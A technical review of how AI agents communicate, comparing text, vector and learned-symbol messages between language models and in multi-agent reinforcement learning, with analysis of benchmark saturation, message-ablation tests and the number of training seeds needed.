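| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 37.5 | 75.0 | 72.1 | 78.0 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 40.1 | 92.8 | 84.7 | 93.8 |
| Science facts (OpenBookQA) | 43.4 | 92.6 | 80.8 | 92.8 |
| Split evidence (HotpotQA) | 32.3 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| Split evidence (2WikiMultihopQA) | 26.5 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 39.5 |

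Averaged over all model pairs, vectors beat text by 5.85 points when the models saw the same question and by 6.41 points when the evidence was split between them. Sending wrong messages removed the gain, so this method transmits content.

The vectors' lead over text on shared questions probably has little to do with capacity. The sender's score comes from the answer in its draft, so a receiver that copied that answer would score 92.8% on ARC-Challenge. The small receiver scored only 84.7% after reading the draft. Across the five shared-question benchmarks, vectors from the 8-billion-parameter sender beat text by 8.1 points on average, but beat the sender's own answers by only 1.9. About three quarters of the lead would therefore disappear if the receiver learned to copy the sender's answer, and naming one of four options takes only two bits.

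The other difference is that Wu and colleagues trained about a million parameters to help the receiver use the vectors, but none to help it use the text. A fair comparison would give the text condition the same amount of training.

The split-evidence results support vectors more strongly. On HotpotQA, vectors beat the better of the two models working alone by 7.3 points. The keys and values can contain evidence that the sender read but left out of its draft. The text arm was again fairly weak, because the sender wrote an answer instead of a note listing its evidence. In six of the 14 split-evidence settings, the receiver did better with no message than with vectors. The method also doesn't save the sender any writing, because the sender has to finish its draft first.

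*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that depends on the content of the messages. The agents are copies of Dream-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that starts with a masked answer and revises it repeatedly. One copy received the slot to look up, out of ten, and another received the table. They solved the task every time with trained vector messages and 9.8% of the time without messages. Each message held 4 × 128 numbers at 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, although naming a slot takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. One word of text would have been enough, but the experiment did not test text messages.

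In a second task, each agent had one of the two facts needed for a science question with eight options. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with four exchanges and 87.8% with a single exchange just before the answer. Repeated early messages seem to have interfered with each agent's own reasoning. The training encouraged messages to preserve the answer label, and the sender could see the question and the options. Some of the gain could therefore come from the sender passing on its own guess at the answer, which takes three bits, rather than its fact.

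### Text that helps, does nothing or hurts

Text doesn't always help either, even when it contains the right information. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), a sender with a broad view of a task wrote at most 128 tokens to a receiver that chose the next step. A step was correct if the receiver picked both the right target, such as a file, and the right action. The accuracies shown are percentages for the main receiver, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

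| Benchmark | No message | Full context | Message from 80B model | Message from 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding code) | 63.3 | 29.4 | 77.5 | 56.5 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 88.9 | 90.3 | 65.3 | 91.7 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |

The larger sender's messages helped on ContextBench and on RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, where accuracy rose from 64.2% to 83.3%. They made no difference on τ-bench and hurt considerably on ToolSandbox and BFCL, where the receiver was already within two points of its score with the full context and so had almost nothing to gain. On ContextBench, the receiver did much worse with the full context than with no message, probably because the small model couldn't find the relevant part.

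The term "Bayes-sufficient" describes a message that preserves everything in the context that is relevant to the right action. Xie and colleagues express the advantage of such a message over the full context as

$$\text{burden saved} - \text{information omitted} - \text{decoder mismatch},$$

where the mismatch measures how much harder the receiver finds the message to use than the full text. A sufficient message omits nothing relevant but can still have a large mismatch. They prove that for some tasks and receivers, the full context gives no errors while a sufficient message gives an error rate close to one half. To see how this can happen, imagine a message that names the right one of two files by a code number that the receiver can't look up. The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common.

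Rewriting messages between language-model agents in a strict format without changing the target lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on τ-bench and by 6 on ContextBench. When eight models received identical messages on ContextBench, their accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 73.1%. The worst model, MiniMax-M2.5, picked the right target 61.3% of the time but usually chose the wrong action. The harm on ToolSandbox also depended on the models. With GPT-5.4 as the sender, all six OpenAI receivers scored at least 99%, compared with 65–80% without messages.

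The study did not test vectors or learned symbols, but its small receiver also failed to use an answer already in the message, which is a plausible reason for Draft-KV's lead over text.

### Codes that language models invent

Very few studies train new symbol codes between large language models. In the closest work, models invent compact notations without any change to their weights. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had models write "cards" that each define a set of symbols, a grammar and rules for use. The researchers tested the cards on training questions, kept those that gave correct answers with few tokens, and had the models improve them over several generations. For each new question, a model then chose one or more cards to reason with.

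Qwen3-8B solved 87.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using 878 tokens on average, and 86.8% with the invented notations, using 257. On harder competition problems (AIME), accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.7% with the notations, and the saving was proportionally smaller, from 4,234 tokens to 2,361. In a separate run on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 92.8% with the notations and 92.5% with PAL, a method that writes short programs, but the notations used 90 tokens instead of 148. These counts include only the tokens that the models write. The models also have to read the cards, which are 500 to 2,000 tokens long, although a server can store and reuse them.

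This is weak evidence about communication, because every agent sees the whole question and none has private information to pass on. The experiment mostly shows that models can reason in shorthand. The notations also draw on mathematics and English, so their symbols had meaning from the start, unlike those in emergent communication.

Zhu and colleagues tested messages written in BabelTele, a shorthand that models produced when asked to rewrite documents as densely as possible, mixing abbreviations, symbols, emojis and several languages. The rewritten texts kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. Their tokens were much harder for Qwen3-8B to predict, with perplexity rising from 14.94 to 301 (3.9 to 8.2 bits per token). People answered fewer questions correctly from these texts than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate.

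Other models could often read the shorthand without training, but with varying accuracy. In one test, DeepSeek kept 96% of its usual accuracy when reading GPT-5.4's version and 74% when reading Kimi's. GPT-5.4 compressed less, which probably explains part of the difference. Very strong compression made the readers reason for longer, which offset some of the savings.

Two other studies are closer to the classic experiments. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents play a signalling game with a few meaningless tokens and no natural language. They have to build conventions from their memory of earlier rounds, and the study varies the kind of memory. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a referential game to test whether models that already know a human language develop variants suited to the task. According to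 the paper, creating an entirely new protocol is a significant challenge for models trained mainly on natural language.

Learned symbol codes are also in less demand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls emergent communication between language models "typically undesirable" because people want to read what agents tell each other. People can't read internal vectors either, but vectors can save the time needed to write a message, while agents still have to write a symbol code one token at a time.

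## Why small tasks stop telling methods apart

On school mathematics questions, language-model agents did about as well with a message about the wrong question as with one about the right question. Such a task can't show whether text or vector messages work better, and many smaller tasks have the same problem. A benchmark is saturated when the differences between methods are too small to detect.

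The smallest gap we can detect between two methods depends on how much their training runs vary. Suppose each method has five runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 3 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.9 points, so a true gap of less than about 4 points can easily be mistaken for chance. On one of the SMACv2 maps, the whole headroom is less than 4 points.

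### The causes of saturation

The table gives one earlier case for each cause. The floor is the score from guessing, except in the grid task, where it is the score of trained agents after the researchers silenced them.

| Cause | Task | Bits needed | Floor | Top score | What it can still separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few bits are enough | Pick one of two photographs | 1 | 50% | 100% | What the symbols refer to |
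| Gradients join the agents | Pick one of 77 customer questions | 6.3 | 1.3% | 98.9% | How short messages can be |
| Messages are barely needed | Reach two goals on a fully visible 6×6 grid | 0 | 88.6% | 89.4% | How well agents move |
| All methods reach the top | Pick one of 16 photographs | 4 | 6.3% | Above 99.7% | Little, without more candidates |
| Training fails | Match a question to one of 77 topics | 6.3 | 1.3% | 92.5% | Ways of training symbols |

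When the receiver chooses between two photographs, even a random code works well. If the sender assigns each photograph one of ten symbols at random, the receiver can be right 95% of the time. With 100 symbols the figure is 99.5%, so a continuous vector of any length can improve accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

Agents rarely develop a richer code than the task requires. The photographs in this game came from about 500 categories. Naming a category would take about 9 bits (log₂ 500), but Lazaridou and Baroni note that two symbols could be enough to solve the game. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) reports that agents consistently settle on codes close to the simplest one that works.

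Agents have much less need to agree on a code when gradients pass through the channel. Lazaridou and Baroni argue that only a discrete bottleneck makes these simulations genuinely multi-agent, because a continuous channel gives each agent access to the other's internal states. In the customer-question game, the sender could nearly copy its vector into the message, so the high score is weak evidence of a shared language. Quantised messages trained with the same gradient did equally well, so the gradient matters more here than whether the messages are continuous.

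In the grid task from *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, both agents have all the information, and they can settle on different goals without messages. They still failed in about one episode in ten, but better messages could hardly have prevented those failures.

Methods can also all score close to the maximum on a task that requires agents to communicate many bits. In two-player Hanabi, for example, a standard algorithm scores within half a point of perfect. Hanabi games take little compute to simulate, so researchers can measure differences that small, but such differences are a poor reason to prefer one code over another.

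A training failure, by contrast, produces a large gap that is easy to attribute to the wrong cause. In the topic game, the gap between Gumbel-softmax and quantised messages can't show that vectors are better than symbols, because both kinds of message are discrete. Carmeli and colleagues summarised the earlier evidence as "the more discrete the channel, the worse the system's performance", but their own results with quantised messages contradict this.

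### Predator-prey with a rising penalty

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) has the clearest test of when agents need messages, because it varies only the penalty setting $p$ in a single task. Four agents hunt two moving prey on a 7×7 grid. The team earns 20 points when two agents catch a prey together. It loses $4|p|$ points when an agent tries to catch one alone, and 0.04 points at every step.

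Ignoring the cost of time, an attempt pays off on average if the chance $q$ that a teammate joins in satisfies

$$20q - 4|p|\,(1-q) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{4|p|}{20 + 4|p|}.$$

| Penalty setting | Cost of trying alone | Chance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 2 | 9% | Messages not critical |
| −0.75 | 3 | 13% | Agents fail without messages |
| −1.00 | 4 | 17% | Agents fail without messages |

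The agents without messages used QMIX and VDN, two algorithms that train a team by splitting its value estimate among the agents. At the two higher penalties, only CommNet and the study's own method, MARC, succeeded. TarMAC and MASIA failed even though their agents could communicate. All the messages were continuous (MARC sends ten numbers per agent), so the study shows when communication helps but not which kind of message works best.

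It is also unclear whether the agents lacked information. Raising the penalty hides nothing from them and only increases the loss from a wrong guess about a teammate. The chance of being right needed to justify a guess rises by just four percentage points between the setting where silent agents cope and the one where they fail, so the failure looks more like a learning problem.

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a matrix game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 8 if both choose the first, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. While the teammate is still choosing at random, the first action earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 ≈ −5.3 on average, and each of the others earns −12/3 = −4. Each agent therefore learns to avoid the action that would be best if both took it, a problem called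 relative overgeneralisation. QMIX estimated the value of the best pair of actions at −7.76 instead of 8.

Zhang and colleagues changed only how agents explore. A second network estimates the highest return each action can bring, and exploring agents favour actions with high estimates. The network learns mainly from returns above its estimate, so teammates' mistakes don't lower the estimate. In a predator-prey task where a catch earns 10 points, this let agents that saw only 5×5 cells and sent no messages succeed at penalties of −2 and −4. Ordinary QMIX agents learned to do nothing and scored 0.

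Zhang and colleagues' task has a cost of 2 and a reward of 10, the same ratio as the 4 and 20 in the harshest setting of Pina and colleagues' 2026 study. Ordinary VDN learned the best policy without messages in Zhang and colleagues' task but failed in Pina and colleagues' task. The tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the silent agents in the 2026 study could have succeeded. But it does mean that "necessary" in that study applies only to two algorithms as the researchers trained them. A stronger silent baseline might have moved the threshold or removed it.

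Other predator-prey experiments fit this reading. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) reports that VDN matched a more elaborate method when there was no penalty but failed completely at penalties of −1.5 and beyond, and it attributes the failure to relative overgeneralisation. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a central controller and fully separate agents scored about the same without a penalty, which leaves almost no room for messages to improve the score.

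Messages don't guarantee success when the penalty is high, either. In *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021), where a catch earned 10 points, CommNet failed at penalties of −1.25 and harsher. However, it coped with a penalty that was harsher relative to the reward in the 2026 study.

The method in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded at −5, where agents trained with the existing methods tested stopped trying to catch prey. Its agents choose provisional actions, pass them to one another's networks and choose again, possibly several times per step. The paper presents this as a way of estimating values, but the provisional actions work as small discrete messages with fixed meanings.

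### Testing whether the messages matter

A difference in reward between communicating and silent agents doesn't show what the messages did. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separated two conditions that earlier work had often treated as one. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means some message changes how the receiver behaves, compared with receiving a vector of zeros. Most measures in use at the time tested only for positive signalling.

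One of these was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Speaker consistency is zero if an agent's message reveals nothing about its next action. Lowe and colleagues measured it in games where two agents see a table of payoffs, exchange symbols and then act. The payoffs change at random every round, and the agents' interests only partly coincide. With two actions each, speaker consistency was 0.202, compared with 0.001 for random messages and a maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so one agent seemed to be announcing its next move.

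The researchers then trained new agents while replacing their messages with random symbols before delivery. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, and the average reward was 1.42, compared with 1.43 for agents with a working channel.

The correlation came from the network's design. The action and the message were two outputs of the same hidden layers, which grouped situations by the action the agent was about to take. Even an untrained message output scored 0.171. Giving messages their own network lowered the figure to 0.028. The agents had little reason to listen, because they could predict their partner's action about as well from the payoff table alone.

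Correlating one agent's message with the other agent's action can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the first agent always announces its action truthfully and the second picks the best response. If the payoffs change between rounds, the best response to "I will take action 1" is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2. Averaged over many rounds, the announcement and the response look unrelated, even though the second agent relies on the announcement every time.

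Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, and measuring how the receiver's action probabilities respond. In 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight, this measure was within 2% of the value it would have if messages had no influence.

Silencing trained agents is a cruder intervention because networks can react badly to inputs they rarely met in training. Replacing messages with zeros may therefore lower the score even if the messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch without the channel to measure what it contributes, but the silent agents may fail to train, as the predator-prey results show.

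Since then, researchers have increasingly used wrong-message tests like the one on school mathematics. These avoid the problem because the receiver still gets input in a familiar form. The table combines results from Gazzaev and colleagues and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, in percentage points of accuracy. The first difference is always the sum of the other two.

| Task and model | Right message minus none | Wrong message minus none | Right message minus wrong |
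|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Dream-7B | +8.2 | −25.8 | +34.0 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

On the science questions, silencing the messages suggests that they help modestly, but the receiver depended heavily on their content and did much worse with a wrong message than with none. On school mathematics, the smaller Qwen model's messages seem to have no effect, but comparing them with a wrong message shows two effects that nearly cancel. On competition mathematics, more than half of the gain remained even when the message was about a different problem. The larger model was tested on only 60 questions, so a difference of 1.67 points is a single question.

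*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* adds a comparison in which the receiver generates its own message with the same amount of computation. If the receiver does as well with this message as with the sender's, the sender contributed nothing.

The replacement test also works for learned symbols. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) swaps a symbol for a shuffled one and measures the change in the receiver's action probabilities while holding its situation fixed. The paper notes that an effect doesn't show that the symbol has a meaning people could understand. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) shuffles messages among agents finding paths around one another, which lowers their success. It notes that such tests show what a trained policy relies on, not how well agents would do after retraining without those messages. Comparisons of message types need both shuffling tests and retraining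 without messages.

Even a positive result can be weak, because under the 2019 definition an agent counts as listening if it reacts to one message in one rare situation. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak requirement and adds stricter versions.

### Small games and the study of language

Researchers who study how languages form don't need one method to outscore another. Perfect scores can help them, because differences between codes then can't come from differences in success. In Kondylidis and colleagues' signalling game, for example, pairs that used the signals in opposite ways scored as well as pairs that shared a code.

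Lazaridou and Baroni review several findings of this kind. In one game, an agent that knew a fruit and an agent that knew two tools had to choose the better tool for the fruit. The agents used different codes for the same meanings depending on their role. In another experiment, two communities of agents of similar size came into contact and developed a mixed code simpler than either original, much as human communities develop pidgins.

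People use short words for common meanings, but agents in one referential game used their longest messages for the most frequent inputs. Long messages take a network no effort to send and are easier for the receiver to tell apart. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reports that neural agents, like people, learn a language more easily if parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning. Unlike people, they can generalise well without such a language.

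Studying how words arise is a good reason to keep small games, but their easy solutions cause trouble there too. Agents that can name images of random noise aren't a good model of how words for animals arise. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game about objects with attributes such as colour and shape, where agents struggled to develop the obvious code with one symbol for each value. The agents developed it only after the researchers greatly reduced the number of symbols and removed one agent's memory.

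## What a benchmark would have to contain

A benchmark can compare kinds of message only if messages matter in its tasks and every kind gets the same chance to work. Chauhan and Bera (2026) came closest to meeting both conditions in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, which compared a hand-written protocol with a learned one of the same size.

### Two bits against two bits

Chauhan and Bera trained pairs of simulated robots on three tasks. One robot observes a hidden value with four possible settings, such as which of four sectors contains the goal, and the other must act on it. Each message is one of four symbols (2 bits), just enough to identify the setting. The hand-written sender encodes the setting directly, while the learned sender picks a symbol from a learned codebook. An oracle channel with no size limit is the full-information reference. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes,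 averaged over 25 training runs.

| Task | Silence | Learned | Hand-written | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone guides a ground vehicle | 0.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Two arms carry a bar | 49.4 | 56.2 | 93.6 | 98.4 |
| Two humanoids carry a box | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Only the bar task separates the methods. The humanoids hold their box by fixed handles, so each one can tell from its own joint readings where the other is heading. In the drone task, any reasonable code works. In the bar task, the hand-written code closes 90% of the gap and the learned code closes 14%. The learned code's lead over silence could be due to chance.

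The bar task works well because it has a switch that hides the bar and the partner's hand from one arm and leaves everything else unchanged. An arm that can see the bar move can simply follow it. Hiding this information is a better way to create headroom than the rising penalty that Pina and colleagues used, which hides nothing.

The learned code failed even though 2 bits were enough, so Chauhan and Bera looked for the reason in training. When they started the learned sender with a receiver that already understood the hand-written code, success rose to 85.7%. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the trained receiver, because these runs also inherited trained movements and got twice as much training in total. RIAL, which learns symbols from reward alone, reached 69.1%, and a straight-through version of DIAL's noisy unit reached 48.6%. How far the learned code fell behind therefore depended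 on the training method, but no method that started from scratch came near the hand-written code.

The study has no structured protocol and doesn't vary channel noise, and its main comparison uses a single message size.

### A task with adjustable headroom

A simple task would allow all of these comparisons. A scout sees a target somewhere on a 64×64 map and sends one message of $B$ bits at the start. A worker starts in one corner, senses only its own cell, and has 126 steps to reach the target, exactly enough for the farthest cell. A worker given the target's location can therefore always succeed. Without a message, the worker visits at most 127 of the 4,096 cells and succeeds about 3% of the time, so communication can raise the success rate by about 97 points.

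A simple hand-written code divides the map into $2^B$ equal square blocks, and each message identifies the block that contains the target. The worker walks to that block and searches it with its remaining steps.

| Bits | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block code | 3% | 9% | 31% | 88% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Upper limit for any code | 3% | 12% | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The upper limit follows from treating each message as a choice of route. A 4-bit message selects one of 16 routes, which together cover at most 16 × 126 + 1 = 2,017 cells. The block code covers fewer because the worker spends steps crossing cells where it knows the target isn't. A learned code could therefore beat the block code at 4 bits, but so could a carefully hand-designed one.

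Consistent with this, Chauhan and Bera prove in general that the best message under a size limit depends on what changes the receiver's choice, not on everything the sender sees. In one small example, the code that best reconstructed the state lost 47% of the value of communicating.

### The six arms

At each message size, the experiment would compare:

- **No messages.** The worker has the same network but receives a constant in place of the message.
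- **Full information.** The worker receives the target's coordinates.
- **Hand-written protocol.** A designer writes the best code they can for each message size and noise level.
- **Structured protocol.** The designer reserves half the bits for the target's row and half for its column, and training decides which rows or columns share a value.
- **Rounded vector.** The scout learns a vector, and a program rounds it to $B$ bits. For 12 bits, this could be six numbers with four levels each.
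- **Learned symbols.** The scout learns to use a finite alphabet. For 12 bits, this could be three symbols from an alphabet of 16.

The last two arms have the same 4,096 possible messages but differ in how the sender learns and in whether similar messages tend to have similar meanings. With 2 bits, even the format can be identical, since two numbers rounded to two levels each are two binary symbols. Because the training method matters so much, the learned-symbol arm should include at least one method that learns from reward alone and one that uses gradients.

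Messages would be 4, 6, 12 or 24 bits long, and the channel would either be clean or flip 5% of bits. At 24 bits, the hand-written arm could use the Golay code to protect the position from flipped bits. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) also treats message loss as a property of the scenario, in a model meant to cover different channel conditions. Four arms at four sizes and two noise levels make 32 conditions, and the two arms without a size limit bring the total to 34. Pairing scouts and workers from separate runs requires no additional training.

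### What has to be equal

Using the same network in every arm isn't enough if messages also help agents in ways unrelated to communication. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows this problem in a comparison of agents with and without memory. On a small grid task, agents with memory beat agents without it by 25 percentage points. But a memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points once it received the current time step, so most of the apparent advantage of memory came from keeping track of time. Messages can also help agents keep track of time, so the silent arm needs a recurrent network and the time step.

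Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for every arm, on training seeds that don't count towards the final results. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run.) Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for the same-size network, and its average success during training ranged from 0.12 to 0.62. An arm that keeps another arm's settings could lose because of those settings alone. Reveron-Fonseca also tested the final agents on 64 new maps, opened only once, after fixing the analysis. Equal training has to include everything an arm learns from, such as pre-trained receivers or a program's descriptions of what the agents see.

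The full-information arm needs particular care, because agents may be unable to use what they receive. For example, Xie and colleagues tested a small model on software repair tasks. It got 5.2% of steps right with the full context and 52.1% with messages from a larger model. This risk is small in the map task, because the worker receives only two coordinates.

### Which result would support which claim

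| Claim | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reward at equal bits | Arms with the same $B$ and noise | A lead larger than a margin chosen beforehand |
| Fewer bits at equal reward | The smallest $B$ that closes 90% of the gap | A smaller $B$, on clean and noisy channels |
| Better work with strangers | Scouts and workers from separate runs | A higher score in mixed pairs |
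| Faster learning | The area under the learning curve | A larger area after equal training |

The first claim depends on which baseline the learned symbols are compared with. If they outperform the rounded vector but do worse than the hand-written protocol, the result is evidence for symbols over vectors, but not for learned messages over designed ones. To show that learned languages are better in general, the symbols would have to outperform both of these baselines and the structured protocol.

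To support the second claim, researchers have to show that two scores are about equal, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that. Chauhan and Bera's hand-written code beat the learned code with a pre-trained receiver by 7.9 points (p = 0.09). They rightly didn't call this a tie, because the true lead could plausibly be as large as 15.5 points. Researchers should set a margin, such as 5 points, and claim equality only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

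Tests that pair agents from different runs also need a baseline that ignores messages. In the drone task, learned pairs succeeded 98.0% of the time with their own partners and 14.4% with partners from other runs. A vehicle that ignored all messages and drove to a sector on its own script would have succeeded 24.2% of the time, so using messages from an unfamiliar partner was worse than ignoring them. The best relabelling of the symbols that the researchers found recovered only about a sixth of the loss. The 25 runs gave 600 mixed pairs, but the results aren't independent, since every run appears in 48 pairs.

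Many studies measure learning speed by when an agent first passes a threshold, but this is unreliable. Reveron-Fonseca found that 76% of the variation in whether an agent passed such a threshold came from randomness in the test episodes. Detecting a 10-point gap with this measure would take about 100 seeds, compared with about ten for the final success rate. The area under the learning curve uses the whole curve and doesn't depend on a sharp threshold.

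### How many training runs

The number of seeds follows from a standard formula. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the true difference to detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), each method needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

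seeds. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) gives the rounded version, $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$, and credits it to the statistician Jacob Cohen.

On the SMACv2 Terran map, Bae and colleagues measured a headroom of 3.08 points and a standard deviation of 5.4 for the silent agents. Suppose one kind of message closes half the gap more than another, so that $\delta$ = 1.54. Then

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times 5.4^2}{1.54^2} \approx 193.$$

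With five seeds, the study has about a 7% chance of detecting such a difference, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm.

A headroom of 30 points would require far fewer seeds, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference to be detected. The table assumes the same standard deviation of 5.4. For the smallest numbers of seeds, it uses a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from a few runs.

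| Difference to detect | Seeds, headroom of 3.08 | Seeds, headroom of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the headroom | 193 | 4 |
| A quarter | 772 | 10 |
| A tenth | 4,825 | 52 |

The number of seeds needed to detect half the headroom depends on the ratio of the headroom to the standard deviation between runs, so large headroom doesn't help if the variation grows with it. In Chauhan and Bera's bar task the headroom is 49 points, but the reported confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 30, because some runs solve the task and others fail. Detecting half the headroom there takes about 24 seeds, almost exactly the number they used. About a dozen seeds are enough when the ratio is 2.5, but on the Terran map it is 0.57.

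Even 193 is a rough figure, because the standard deviation is itself estimated from five runs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 15.5, which implies between about 70 and 1,600 seeds. Estimates from three runs are even less certain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning a language model, three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, reports two tasks where the results of three runs agreed by chance and were contradicted by the results of the next 17.

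Small samples can also produce differences that don't exist. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two algorithms on a simulated running robot with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.031, although the two actually performed equally well. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the methods to have different standard deviations. Standard deviations also differ on the Terran map, where LMAC's was only 2.8, so comparing a method like it with the silent agents would take about 122 seeds per method instead of 193.

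Researchers can reduce the number of seeds they need by pairing runs, so that every method uses the same seeds and maps. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 193 seeds fall to about 97, but if they are uncorrelated, pairing saves nothing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference, then calculating the number of seeds from that estimate and the smallest difference worth finding. A study needs more seeds if it tests several claims. Testing all four claims in the earlier table, with the 5% false-alarm rate divided among them, raises the 193 seeds to about 275.

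The map experiment would take 34 × 12 = 408 training runs with 12 seeds per condition, and 6,562 with 193. The smaller number is realistic for a simple task. Reveron-Fonseca completed 188 runs in about 30 hours on one laptop processor, and Kaszyński used 20 to 80 seeds per condition with roughly 120 hours of GPU time in total.

### How the existing candidates compare

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Foraging Games. Two agents on a 5×5 grid must together pick up the more valuable of two items, but each sees the value of only one. They can't see each other, and each sends one of four symbols per step, so an agent can send at most 20 bits in a ten-step episode.

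Without messages, the agents can succeed at most half the time, unless they learn something by bumping into each other. They reach that score if both always go to the first agent's item. They also reach it if each goes to its own item when that item's value is high and to the other item when it is low, because they then meet only when one value is high and the other low. Trained agents with messages succeeded more than 95% of the time, so the headroom is close to 50 points.

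In a harder test, where both items had high values, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time and trained silent agents 40%. A fixed rule could achieve 50%, and messages closed 70% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. Measured from the silent agents' score, the figure would be 75%.

The games are also useful for testing how well agents communicate with different partners. Agents that trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time together but 6.5% with a copy of themselves. Agents that trained in groups of three succeeded 94.4% of the time with copies of themselves. In a ring of 15 agents, where each trained with its two neighbours and itself, success fell as the distance between partners grew. The games don't include a hand-written protocol, continuous vector messages or any variation in message size or noise.

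*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses multi-task suites to test whether one network can learn several tasks at once with the same kind of message, a vector of ten numbers. The table compares the average win rate of its method with that of the best method without messages.

| Suite | With messages | Best without |
|---|---|---|
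| Collecting diamonds and food, two agents | 98 | 99 |
| Collecting diamonds and food, three agents | 98 | 83 |
| StarCraft, Marines | 68 | 69 |
| StarCraft, Stalkers and Zealots | 91 | 41 |
| Football | 78 | 67 |

The silent methods use different networks, so these gaps don't measure the value of messages. The choice of network and training matters a lot, since two other methods with messages won at most 6% on average in any suite. Zhu, Dastani and Wang removed parts of their method to see what each contributed, but didn't test the same network without messages. In the collecting tasks, agents also appear to receive their distances to all other objects, so they may have little to tell each other beyond who goes where.

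*Math Takes Two* (April 2026) is one of the few recent benchmarks built specifically for communication. A speaker uses a string of at most eight characters to describe an image showing a number of objects, and a listener picks the matching image. The 100 test questions use objects and quantities that the agents haven't seen before, which makes them a good test of how agents handle new situations. But the string format rules out vector messages, and with 100 questions, chance alone can move one run's score by about 5 points.

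Standard test sets in 2026 still consist largely of older tasks. Zuo and colleagues, for example, used Hallway, Traffic Junction and several StarCraft collections. On SMACv2, Zhao and colleagues found that full information raised the reward by 2.6 to 2.9 points from floors between 11.4 and 14.8. In football, it raised the reward from 0.79 to 0.89 with MAPPO. These gains are more promising than the Terran win rates, but we can't calculate how many seeds the tasks need without knowing the variation between runs.

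| Candidate | Room for messages | Message size | Strong hand-written code | Tests with strangers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Small with two players | Fixed by the rules | Yes | Yes | No vectors |
| Bridge | Not measured | Fixed by the rules | Yes | Some | No vectors, no floor |
| Radio access | Depends on traffic | Adjustable | Yes, in standards | Rare | No shared task with all six arms |
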